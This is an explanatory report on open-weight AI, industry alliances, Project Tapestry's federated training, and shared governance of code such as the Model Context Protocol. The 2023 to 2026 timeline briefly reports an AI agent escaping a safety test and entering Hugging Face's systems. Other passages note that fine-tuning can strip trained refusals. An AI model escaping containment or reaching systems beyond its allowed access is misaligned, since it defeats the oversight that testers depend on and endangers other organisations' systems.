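# Open-Source AI Alliances and Industry Groups: What They Share, Who Joins and How They Affect Model Release

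## Open models and why companies organise around them

An open-source AI alliance is a group of companies, universities or foundations that cooperate on AI models anyone can download. Members may write software together or test models for dangers, and many also want to influence the laws that will govern such models. The two best-known groups are the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023, and the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip company Nvidia launched in July 2026.

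### What a developer releases

A language model is a long calculation. Software turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them, layer by layer, with a fixed set of other numbers called weights. The result is a probability for each fragment of text (a token) that could come next. The weights are set during training, when a computer repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve them. What the model has learned is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them, the code for the calculation and enough hardware can run the model.

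Most leading companies keep their models' weights private. Customers use these closed models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the developer's computers. In *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, Shivam compares this to renting a car without being allowed to examine the engine. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, even if the developer keeps other parts of it private.

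A hospital or ministry that has the file can run the model on its own machines, offline if necessary, so confidential data never leaves the building. Researchers can also study how the model works internally. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some of this research needs direct access to the weights, which an API alone does not give.

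Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. In Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, gives the example of researchers in Lausanne who built an open medical model with the Red Cross and tuned it to humanitarian guidelines. Some closed vendors also sell fine-tuning, but they decide which training data to accept, and they keep the resulting weights.

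Finally, a user who has the weights can keep running a model after the vendor withdraws it or changes its terms, which customers of closed models cannot do. Shivam reports that in mid-2026 a US export-control directive restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two closed models from the American developer Anthropic, until the government lifted it on 30 June. A firm with weights on its own disks could technically have kept its model running, though such a directive might still have had legal consequences for it.

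Anyone can download an open-weight model, but not everyone has the hardware to run one. Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file is about 1.1 terabytes. The model uses only 55 billion of its weights for any one token, which saves computation, but the machines running it still have to keep the rest available. Many users of large open-weight models will therefore rent them from a hosting company. They can choose among hosts, since any firm with servers may offer the same weights if the licence permits it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* credits this competition with pushing prices towards the cost of computing.

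### What the developer loses

With a closed model, the vendor's systems handle every request, so the vendor can look for abuse, close an account, repair a fault for all customers at once, or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a copy of an open model on somebody else's machine. It cannot see what people do with the copy, and a repair reaches only those users who install it. A developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later, but opening it is irreversible. Tse and colleagues make these points although they have little reason to be hostile to open models, since one of the two organisations behind their framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open-weight models itself.

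The loss matters most for safeguards, the measures developers use to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are trained into the weights, such as refusals of certain requests. Others run on the vendor's servers, such as filters that scan questions and answers, or monitoring for suspicious accounts. A download includes only the trained refusals, and fine-tuning can remove them. Fine-tuning can also weaken them by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which this happened with ordinary, harmless data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for testing open-weight models after malicious fine-tuning, because their behaviour at release is a poor guide to the worst case.

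In July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter against early restrictions on open weights. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the companies acknowledged that a developer cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. The dispute over open release is about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools.

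Keeping weights private does not fully protect a model either. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which requires only asking the other model a large number of questions. Anthropic alleged in June 2026 that operators associated with the Chinese company Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Shivam reports that Alibaba denied the allegation. Distillation is also a routine way to make small, cheap models, so companies that complain about it usually object to the unauthorised kind.

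The sharpest arguments concern frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Open-weight models tend to trail the most capable closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, though that figure comes from a 2025 estimate and the gap changes with every major release.

### From closed to fully open

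A system's degree of openness depends on which parts the developer publishes. Amazon sells both closed and open-weight models. Customers can use its closed Nova models only through Amazon's cloud, but they can rent the open-weight Ergo there or download it and run it themselves.

Even a downloadable model may come with conditions. Ergo's licence restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue, ABC Money reports. Most businesses can still use the model internally, but the restriction limits who can build a hosting business on it. The licence for Mistral Medium 3.5, from the French company Mistral, also limits commercial use by companies above a revenue threshold.

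K2 Horizon is at the most open end of the range. IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released this family of six models in September 2026 with weights, training data, code and a description of its methods, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. It also released intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. With these, other researchers can trace how a model developed and try to reproduce the result, which they couldn't do from the final weights alone. The largest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion weights, about a third as many as Ergo.

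| | Closed service | Weights only | Weights with code and data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current example | Amazon's Nova | Amazon's Ergo | IFM's K2 Horizon |
| Run it on one's own machines | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune it | Only if the vendor offers this | Yes | Yes |
| Study what went into the training | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Developer can recall or monitor it | Yes | No | No |

Many releases fall between these points. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights and training methods of its R1 model but not the data, according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Full openness remains rare among prominent models. Tech.eu reports that Mozilla examined 16 notable releases for a September 2026 report and found that none came with the complete data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires for AI. The Initiative maintains the standard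 definition of open-source software.

Companies often use "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably, but "open-source" is the stricter label. Besides the weights, open-source AI must offer freedom of use and enough code and information about the data for people to study and modify the system, although experts still disagree about the exact requirements. Critics call it "open-washing" when someone claims the label without meeting them.

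### Why companies form groups

Companies give away large models even though training them is expensive. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, attributes this to market strategy and therefore expects the practice to last. Amazon fits this explanation. Ron Diamant, a vice president in its chip division, told reporters that no American company with Amazon's reputation was offering an open-weight model and that Amazon had decided to fill the gap, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). Amazon also rents out computers that run Ergo and designs the chips inside them. Economists call such products complements because demand for one rises when the other gets cheaper. A free model can therefore bring in paying customers for chips and cloud services.

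A company can release a model on its own, as Amazon did. It turns to a group when it wants something that one firm cannot easily produce, or that others would not trust if one firm produced it. Companies that do this have four main aims.

One reason companies organise around open models is to share the cost of common technology. Downloaded weights need other software to load them onto chips and feed them requests. SGLang, a free program that Ergo and others run on, does this. If each chip-maker wrote its own version, developers would have to adapt every new model to each one. In November 2026 LMSYS Org, the non-profit behind SGLang, formed a consortium whose founding members include the rival chip-makers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, as well as Google and Meta. The members are to help SGLang's maintainers plan its development, according to the announcement in NewsBreak's *LMSYS Org Forms SGLang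 Consortium with NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Meta* (2026).

Companies also need to agree on standards, beginning with the meaning of "open". Lazzaro (2023) reported in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate* that when the alliance started, IBM's Sriram Raghavan declined to define the term and said members would set up a working group to form a view on the different levels of openness. An agreed scale would let buyers and regulators compare releases, but it would also give the companies that write it some power over who can call a model "open".

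Managing risk is a third aim. Once weights are public, everyone who modifies or hosts the model shares responsibility for its safety and needs tests they can run themselves. Nvidia, Microsoft and partners from the Open Secure AI Alliance published a set of tools for this, Model Risk Bench, on 1 December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes its contents as shared definitions of risks, tests for them, and further training to reduce the weaknesses the tests find.

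The last aim is lobbying. When Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, explained the origins of the Open Secure AI Alliance, he said the White House and Congress were discussing new rules and Nvidia was trying to "get in front of this conversation", according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). One group can serve several aims at once, and its technical work can strengthen its political case.

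The groups take four basic forms:

- A foundation is a non-profit organisation that looks after shared projects under rules that bind all participants, as the Linux Foundation does for open-source software.
- A trade association collects dues from firms in an industry and represents their common interests to governments.
- A project coalition brings organisations together around particular pieces of work, which members can start or join as they see fit.
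- An open letter is a statement that organisations sign, and it creates no standing body and no duty to contribute anything.

A "consortium" is any standing group that pools work, money or rights under agreed rules, so the word fits the first three forms but not a letter. The difference matters when judging a company's commitment. Google and OpenAI both backed the July 2026 letter, but neither joined the Open Secure AI Alliance that followed three days later. A group can also change form. The alliance began as a coalition led by Nvidia and now belongs to the Linux Foundation, which vets new applicants.

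### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- **July 2023:** Meta releases the weights of Llama 2, and researchers soon dispute its claim that the model is open source.
- **December 2023:** IBM and Meta launch the AI Alliance with about 50 founding members.
- **2024:** A US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, concludes that the evidence does not yet justify restrictions on open weights but advises the government to prepare to monitor them, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts.
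- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, and Chinese open-weight models start to draw users worldwide.
- **March 2026:** Nvidia launches the Nemotron Coalition to develop open models with other AI companies.
- **Early to mid-July 2026:** An AI agent running on OpenAI's closed models escapes a safety test and enters the systems of Hugging Face, the main download site for open models.
- **24 July 2026:** Thirty-two companies and industry bodies publish the open letter on open weights, and by 3 August more than 270 organisations have signed it, on Microsoft's count in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).
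- **27 July 2026:** Nvidia and more than 30 other companies form the Open Secure AI Alliance.
- **September 2026:** The Linux Foundation takes over the running of the Open Secure AI Alliance.
- **November 2026:** LMSYS Org forms the SGLang Consortium.
- **1 December 2026:** Amazon releases Ergo, and Nvidia and its partners publish Model Risk Bench.

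## The AI Alliance from 2023 to 2026

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 as a coalition with no legal form of its own. As of 2026, it consists of two non-profit organisations and has more than 200 members. Its main project, Tapestry, is an attempt to train one AI model at sites in several countries without moving their data.

### Founding and growth

At its launch the AI Alliance announced six objectives:

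- develop benchmarks and evaluation tools, including a catalogue of vetted safety tools;
- advance open foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt), particularly multilingual and scientific ones;
- improve the software that lets AI run on different companies' chips;
- support teaching and exploratory research;
- inform the public and policymakers about AI's benefits and risks;
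- encourage open development through events and new initiatives.

None of the six required a member to release a model. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that sharing tools would help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not".

The founding list has 57 names, about a third of them universities. The chip-makers AMD and Intel are on it, as are Hugging Face and two US government agencies, NASA and the National Science Foundation. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent, according to ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?*

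The founders had not yet decided how to run the group. Darío Gil, then head of IBM's research division, said members would next form technical working groups and design a governance structure, which might lead to an external non-profit (Fortune, 2023). They set up a non-profit 18 months later.

The alliance's working groups formed around six focus areas that closely followed its founding objectives. All Things Open's *Introducing the AI Alliance* (2024) lists these as advocacy, trust and safety, applications and tools, foundation models, hardware, and skills and education. By June 2025 the alliance's priorities had shifted towards agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, and hardware was no longer a main area. Alongside agents, the main areas were safety and governance, open data and models, and evaluation.

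The AI Alliance's membership grew fastest early on. In June 2025 the alliance had more than 180 members, over three times as many as at the start. A year later it counted more than 200 organisations in 29 countries. Anthony Annunziata, the IBM director who chaired it, put the number at 205 in the alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline*.

The number of members is a weak guide to how much work they do. An organisation can join the research side for free, although the AI Alliance expects it to contribute time, people or other resources to at least one working group or project. The number of projects is also uncertain. Annunziata spoke of more than 100, whereas Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, an invitation to an alliance briefing, mentions "more than 30" for the same 205 organisations.

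Different ways of counting may explain the gap. Under its governance rules, the AI Alliance runs "managed" projects itself, helps with "supported" projects that a member controls, and recognises "member projects" that members run and support on their own. Counting all three types gives a much larger number than counting only managed and supported projects.

### Two organisations under different tax rules

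On 20 June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two non-profits, a 501(c)(3) research and education lab and a 501(c)(6) trade association. These tax categories are named after the parts of the US tax code that exempt each kind of organisation from income tax.

A 501(c)(3) organisation must serve charitable, scientific or educational purposes. It may lobby on legislation, but lobbying can't be a substantial part of its activities. Many charities instead choose a fixed spending formula, which limits even the largest to $1 million of lobbying a year. A 501(c)(6) organisation serves its members' common business interests, as a chamber of commerce does, and may lobby for those interests without any such limit.

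| | Research lab, 501(c)(3) | Trade association, 501(c)(6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Science, education and charity | Members' common business interests |
| Lobbying | A limited part of its work | No fixed limit if it serves those interests |
| Election campaigns | None | Some, but not as its main activity |
| Cost of joining the alliance's version | Free, with work expected | $1,250 to $75,000 a year in January 2026 |
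| Tax treatment of payments | Donors can usually deduct gifts | Firms can usually deduct dues, except the share for lobbying |

The alliance accordingly assigns lobbying and commercial standards to the association, and research, software, data and education to the lab. However, in August 2026 it listed raising funds for Project Tapestry, which the lab hosts, among the association's purposes. US law permits a trade association to pay for such research, so a company's dues may support both lobbying and the alliance's technical work.

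The lab's application for recognition as a 501(c)(3) was still pending with the Internal Revenue Service at the end of November 2026, according to a notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page. The alliance had already called the lab a registered 501(c)(3) in 2025. The lab can operate while it waits, but donors cannot yet be sure that their gifts are deductible.

Larger payments to the association also bring more influence. In January 2026 companies with fewer than 100 employees paid $1,250 a year, medium-sized ones $15,000 and those with 1,000 or more $50,000. "Anchor members", which could join by invitation only, paid $75,000 and got a seat on the committee that oversees the alliance's whole programme. By late July the AI Alliance had introduced new tiers. Members in the highest tier now get a seat on a policy steering committee, and those one tier below can vote for that committee.

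### Who runs the alliance

Each non-profit has a board that controls its finances, contracts and legal affairs but usually leaves technical decisions to the leaders of individual projects. A separate steering committee, with representatives of 20 members from industry, government, universities and non-profits, reviews strategy and progress across the projects. According to the directors' biographies, the committee has included the software company ServiceNow and Aitomatic, a small industrial AI company.

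IBM and Meta were to chair both boards jointly. Annunziata took IBM's seats, but the 2025 announcement listed only "a representative from Meta" for the others. In early April 2026, almost ten months later, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still had "To be announced" beside Meta's name on both boards. By mid-June the AI Alliance no longer listed the seats.

| Date | Research lab's board | Trade association's board |
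| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | IBM, Meta (unnamed), BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, ETH Zurich (unnamed) | IBM, Meta (unnamed), Aitomatic, ServiceNow |
| April 2026 | The same, with Meta and ETH Zurich still unnamed | The same, with Meta still unnamed |
| June 2026 | IBM, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, Aitomatic | IBM, Aitomatic, BrightQuery |
| August 2026 | IBM, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, Aitomatic, AMI Labs | IBM |
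| Late November 2026 | BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, Aitomatic, AMI Labs | Nobody listed |

Meta therefore appears to have no director on either board, and none of these lists named one. The association still showed Meta as a member in late July 2026. Meta has changed its policy on releasing models since 2023, but nothing the alliance has published connects that change with Meta's absence from the boards. The AMI Labs director in the table is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who co-founded that company after leaving Meta, so he doesn't represent Meta.

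IBM was much more involved. In August, Annunziata chaired the lab and was the only director listed for the association on the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page. The alliance's head of technology and its European lead also came from IBM. In late November, the page no longer listed Annunziata and showed no directors for the association. An error on the page could explain both gaps, so they are weak evidence that IBM has reduced its role.

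### What the members have built

The alliance's output ranges from finished software to plans for future campaigns. Much of the finished work comes from a few members. Aitomatic led work on SemiKong, a language model for the semiconductor industry, and on OpenDXA, a framework for building industrial AI systems. Aitomatic's chief executive, Christopher Nguyen, is also the chief architect of Tapestry.

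| Project | Area | What exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Trusted Data Initiative | Data | A joint effort on the origin and licensing of training data |
| SemiKong | Models | A language model for semiconductor work |
| OpenDXA | Agents and applications | A software framework for industrial AI |
| GEO-Bench-2 | Evaluation | A benchmark for models that analyse geographic data |
| CUBE | Evaluation of agents | A common wrapper, so that developers adapt each benchmark only once |
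| Project Tapestry | Training | Public code and test runs between sites, but no shared base model yet |
| AI Policy Framework | Policy | A plan for 2026 and 2027 |

The data initiative addresses a problem for anyone who wants to publish a fully open model. Open-source programmers normally attach a licence to their code, but people who put text or pictures online rarely do, so a developer may not know whether it can redistribute them. The alliance asks its projects to disclose where their data came from. It uses the Apache 2.0 licence for the models it manages itself, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. It accepts a wider range of licences for models that members control, including some that restrict use on safety grounds.

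The record on safety tools is harder to assess. The founders' most concrete promise was the catalogue of vetted tools, but the alliance's recent posts are more about evaluation, including how companies can test AI applications before relying on them. Such tests are useful for safety, but they don't replace the safeguards that a developer loses when it releases weights.

Whether any of this matters outside the alliance depends on who uses it. The governance rules list sensible measures of use: downloads, contributions and adoption in production. The alliance's 2026 campaign mostly uses other measures, and its figures are targets. It aims for more than $100 million in funding, 500 contributing organisations, 10,000 contributors and 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing, where one GPU-year is one AI chip running for a year. The alliance also claims a community of 50,000 people, but that figure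 doesn't show how many of them use a given tool.

Adoption of members' models is also not always due to the alliance. ServiceNow's Sean Hughes, a founding director of the association, helped create BigCode, the research community behind the StarCoder coding models. According to his biography, StarCoder runs inside ServiceNow's commercial product and raised developers' productivity by 50%. Even if that figure is right, StarCoder already existed when the alliance began, and the founding announcement listed it among models that members had made. Its success therefore reflects the members' earlier work more than the alliance's contribution.

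### How Project Tapestry trains a shared model

On 8 April 2026 the AI Alliance (2026) launched Project Tapestry and named LeCun as its chief science adviser. Tapestry's organisers want many countries and institutions to improve one base model together and then adapt it separately. They call the results "sovereign" models because each owner controls its own version. Open weights already let people adapt a finished model, but a few developers still choose its design and most of its training data. A country or institution can build its own model instead, but it may lack the money, chips and data to make one that people prefer to the leading products.

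The method is called federated training. As the AI Alliance described it after a planning workshop in Paris in May 2026, one cycle works as follows:

1. A central team supplies a shared base model.
2. Each participating site, or node, receives a copy of the weights.
3. The site trains its copy further on its own data and computers.
4. It sends back the changes in the weights. The data stay where they are.
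5. The central team reviews the changes and combines them into a new shared model.
6. Every site receives the new model, and the cycle starts again.

A site can also fine-tune its copy for local use and keep the result. Nguyen calls the arrangement "N+1", meaning any number of independent sites plus one shared core.

The simplest way to combine the changes is to average them. The example below uses invented numbers and a model with only two weights. All three sites start from the same model, but their data push the weights in different directions.

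| | First weight | Second weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared model at the start | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Site A after local training | 0.62 | −0.26 |
| Site B after local training | 0.44 | −0.20 |
| Site C after local training | 0.56 | −0.08 |
| New shared model (average of A, B and C) | 0.54 | −0.18 |

For the first weight, the changes are +0.12, −0.06 and +0.06. Their average, +0.04, takes the shared value from 0.50 to 0.54. A real system does the same arithmetic for billions of weights.

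A plain average gives every site equal influence, even if one has far more data than the others. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the average by each site's share of the data. If Site A held half of the data and the others a quarter each, the new values would be 0.56 and −0.20. The first weight moves closer to Site A's value, and the second ends up where it began because A's decrease now cancels C's increase. Choosing between a plain and a weighted average is a political question as well as a technical one, because it affects whose language and knowledge the model learns best.

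Another choice is how often to merge. In an ordinary data centre, the machines combine their results after every training step. Sites on different continents have slower connections, so they train alone for longer between merges. If Tapestry's members trained a model as large as Amazon's Ergo, each site would send and receive a file of about 1.1 terabytes at every full exchange. That would take about 15 minutes each way over a steady connection of 10 gigabits per second. Compression can reduce the load. Long gaps between merges let the copies drift apart, and averaging several good but very different models can produce a poor one.

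### What stays private and who keeps control

The Paris participants discussed four arrangements for data in Tapestry: data that anyone may share, data that the consortium may train on but not redistribute, data that a site uses locally while returning only weight changes, and data that a site reserves for its own private version. These options could bring in hospitals, companies and archives that could never publish their records, but they also limit how open the result can be. Outsiders could download the shared weights, but they would lack the private data needed to reproduce the training, which they can attempt with K2 Horizon.

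Keeping the data at each site doesn't make them completely secret, because an attacker can sometimes infer details of the data from the weight changes they produce. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical site assigns this problem to a provisional security group. Its planned methods include secure aggregation, which lets the centre see the combined update but not each site's contribution, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the result.

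These protections may conflict with another part of the design. Dean Wampler, the alliance's head of technology, told the Paris workshop that the core should keep a history of contributions and be able to reverse any one of them. That would help if a site sent a faulty or malicious update. In the example above, the core could remove Site C's contribution and average the other two, which gives 0.53 and −0.23. But the core would need Site C's update to do this, and secure aggregation hides it. Reversal also becomes harder in later rounds, because every site is then training a model that already contains the bad update.

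The organisers are more confident about protecting members from each other. Nguyen calls the principle "anti-capture": "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you" because somebody changed strategy. The design largely gives members this protection, since each site holds its own copy of the weights and could continue alone. It gives less protection against a core team that accepts some members' updates and rejects others'. Members would need fair rules for accepting updates, and the alliance intends to put Tapestry under a board of representatives from the major contributors.

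### What the first runs found

The alliance completed Tapestry's first experiments, called Milestone Zero, on 1 September 2026. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page, four sites in three countries took part: the publicly funded Indian AI developer BharatGen, Monash University in Australia, and sites in Sydney and Virginia. They trained and tuned shared models in two proofs of concept, exchanging only weights. The next stage is meant to go "from two nodes to many", which suggests no single run connected all four sites.

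The clearest finding is that halving the number of merges, with the total amount of training held constant, made the result about a third worse. This matters for the project's economics because each additional merge takes time and network capacity. The finding is also consistent with the general problem of drift between copies.

Unequal computing power also caused problems. The Indian site had more GPUs and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. Although the sites were formally training together, the Indian site's copy of the model learned mainly from Indian data for much of the run. Waiting for the slower site would fix this but would leave expensive chips idle. The problem will probably get worse as more countries join, because their resources vary even more.

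When a partner lost its connection, its site kept training from the latest update it had, and no site waited for another beyond a set time. A training run across several countries needs this because a connection will eventually fail.

The least favourable finding came from attempts to adapt models to particular cultures. After the researchers continued training the models on culturally specific material, the models' answers to surveys about values changed, but their behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. A developer who had run only the surveys would have concluded that the adaptation worked. The finding casts doubt on the alliance's statement in June 2026 that it had "already made progress" in aligning models to Vietnamese culture, unless that progress went beyond survey answers. The alliance deserves credit for publishing the result, because cultural adaptation is one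 of the main reasons for a country to join Tapestry.

The performance results from Milestone Zero are less clear. The project page doesn't state the models' size or the measure behind "a third worse". It also doesn't compare the results with those of a model trained in one place on the combined data. That comparison matters most because Tapestry depends on the claim that distributed training can match ordinary training, for which the page cites earlier research. The reported results show that institutions on different continents can exchange weights and keep a training run going, but not how much model quality they lose by training this way.

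### How far this is from frontier training

Tapestry has not yet produced its own base model. Its technical plan allows it to start with someone else's open-weight model and move to a jointly owned one when it has enough computing power, data and experience. The alliance hopes to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and attempt larger runs in the first half of 2027. A frontier-scale effort would start in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if the project reaches thresholds for computing, data and capital.

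BharatGen, a large national programme, has secured 13,640 Nvidia H100 chips and close to 10 billion rupees for its own models, Analytics India Magazine reports. If those chips ran continuously, they would supply in about nine months the 10,000 GPU-years that the alliance hopes to collect from all its donors in 2026. BharatGen has promised to help lead Tapestry's work on distributed training, but the alliance has not announced how many of BharatGen's chips the project may use.

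Some participants also have alternatives to Tapestry. IFM, the Abu Dhabi institute behind K2 Horizon, sent people to the Paris workshop, but it can train such models by itself and would need a good reason to accept slower merges and shared control. Tapestry could offer one if private data from many countries made the joint model noticeably better. In the next stage, scheduled for September to November 2026, the alliance planned to test training with more sites, look for a better method of cultural adaptation and draw up data rules that partners could sign. At the end of November, the project page still listed all three as future work.

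## How rival companies share code, models and patents

The members of Project Tapestry hope to train one model together and share its weights. Most cooperation between AI companies is narrower. Rival companies may have a foundation manage software they share, contribute to a model that one of them trains, or license patents to each other.

| | Code in a foundation | A joint model | A patent cross-licence |
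| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | Model Context Protocol | Nemotron Coalition | Shared AI License Foundation |
| What a member hands over | Code, specifications and the project's name | Data, tests and expertise | Permission to use some of its patents |
| Who owns the result | Contributors keep their copyright, and the foundation holds the name | Nvidia plans to publish the model for anyone to use | Each member still owns its patents |
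| Who decides | Maintainers on the code, paying members on budgets and new projects | Mainly Nvidia | A board of the five founding companies |
| What can stay private | Models and products | Whatever a member doesn't contribute | Models, weights, data and trade secrets |

### Handing code to a foundation

Companies hesitate to build on software that a competitor owns, because the owner could later change the terms or favour its own products. Transferring the project to a foundation reduces this risk. In 2022, Meta gave the Linux Foundation PyTorch, the software many researchers use to build and train models. The resulting PyTorch Foundation now also looks after vLLM, which runs finished models efficiently, and Ray, which spreads a job over many computers. Ray, developed by Anyscale, joined in October 2025, according to PyTorch Foundation (2026).

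The Model Context Protocol (MCP), one example of what companies hand over in such a transfer, is a common format for connecting AI applications to tools such as databases and calendars. Connecting ten applications to fifty tools could take 500 separate connectors without a common format, but only 60 implementations with one, because each application and each tool has to support the format only once. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, and a year later ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it (Linux Foundation, 2025). Anthropic's competitors were therefore relying on a standard that Anthropic controlled.

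In December 2025 Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions, and Block contributed goose, a framework for building agents.

The Linux Foundation told The Stack that it holds the trademarks of AAIF projects. Anyone may copy open-source code, so whoever controls the name decides which version is official. Anthropic could still develop its own variant of MCP, but it would need permission to market it under that name.

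Under Model Context Protocol's published governance rules, contributors keep the copyright in their work, so the foundation doesn't become the sole owner. They normally license new code and specifications under Apache 2.0, which protects users because contributors can't revoke it. The licence also includes a patent licence from each contributor, which a company loses if it sues anyone over a claim that the software infringes its patents.

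Technical control of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) changed least in the move. The announcement said that "little changes" for the project (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Seats in MCP's technical leadership belong to individuals, who keep them if they change employers. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint or remove the core maintainers below them. One lead maintainer, David Soria Parra, is an engineer at Anthropic, and one core maintainer, Nick Cooper, works at OpenAI.

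Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to these rules. A change then needs approval from two-thirds of the core group (six of its eight members as of early December 2026) and from the Linux Foundation's legal entity for such projects. Anthropic's rivals can therefore argue with its engineer and vote against his proposals, but they can't remove him under the current rules.

Companies buy influence over the AAIF through its governing board, which controls the budget and approves new projects. According to The Stack, eight platinum members each paid $350,000 for a seat on the board, while a $200,000 gold membership came with the right to nominate someone for a shared seat. If all 18 founding gold members paid that price, they contributed $3.6 million, compared with $2.8 million from the platinum members. In January 2026 a single director, from the online-shopping company Shopify, joined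 the board to represent the gold members. Nalley (2026), the board's chair, writes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that each platinum member also appoints one person to the technical committee that reviews new projects.

Nalley, who works for Amazon, says this neutral structure allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to create MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display forms and charts inside a conversation. But the extension came out on 26 January 2026, seven weeks after the AAIF's launch, and OpenAI had adopted MCP well before the launch, so the two companies would probably have cooperated anyway. The foundation may still help them keep cooperating if their relations worsen.

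The AAIF had 305 members by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). That month it accepted new projects from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba, four months after Anthropic had accused operators associated with Alibaba of copying Claude's outputs. Donors may also gain commercially. OpenAI's contribution, Open Responses, is a common format for the requests that programs send to models. OpenAI based it on its own API, so developers can move between OpenAI and any other provider that adopts the format without rewriting much code (Deutscher, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*). This makes it easier for customers to leave OpenAI, and for competitors' customers to switch to it.

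A company can do all of this without publishing a model. Anthropic gave away MCP, a connector that works with both closed and open models, but kept Claude's weights private.

### Building one model together

In March 2026 Nvidia launched the Nemotron Coalition with eight AI companies:

- Black Forest Labs, which makes image models;
- Cursor, which makes a coding tool;
- LangChain, which makes software for building agents;
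- Mistral, the French model developer;
- Perplexity, an AI search company;
- Reflection AI, an American developer of open models;
- Sarvam, an Indian model developer;
- Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded.

The coalition's first project is a base model, a general model that needs further training before it can follow instructions well. Nvidia and Mistral develop it together on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's computing service. The other members contribute data, tests and specialist knowledge during the next stage, post-training. For instance, Cursor supplies tests based on real programming work, and LangChain evaluates how well the model uses tools and handles long tasks, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together* in Tom's Hardware.

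This division of labour limits most members' influence. They can make the model better at coding or using tools, but Nvidia and Mistral choose its architecture and most of its training text. Nvidia also supplies the computers and announces the release plans, and Tom's Hardware mentions no joint board or voting rights. Members give up little, since a company can contribute a set of tests and keep its own models and customer data private.

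Nvidia promised in March to open-source the base model on completion and to build its Nemotron 4 family on it. In May, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Nvidia planned to use OpenMDW-1.1 for future Nemotron releases. This single licence covers a model's weights, code, documentation and data, and lets people modify, redistribute and deploy them. A permissive licence applies only to what a developer publishes, so Nvidia could release the weights under it and still keep some of the members' data private.

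Research on earlier projects suggests that one organisation usually keeps control of a joint model. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia, and found five ways of organising such projects.

| Form | Example | Who has the final say |
| --- | --- | --- |
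| One company | Meta's Llama | The company |
| One research institute | AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute, though partners and donors have influence |
| Several research organisations | Germany's OpenGPT-X | The partners, under a joint agreement |
| Volunteers with a non-profit sponsor | EleutherAI's Pythia | A core team at the non-profit |
| Volunteers with a company sponsor | BigScience's BLOOM | The sponsor, Hugging Face |

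Even BigScience, which had more than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations, left some decisions to a few people. Only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief science officer had the final say. An interviewee from EleutherAI, another open research group, still thought BigScience relied too much on committees, which took a lot of time and produced compromises.

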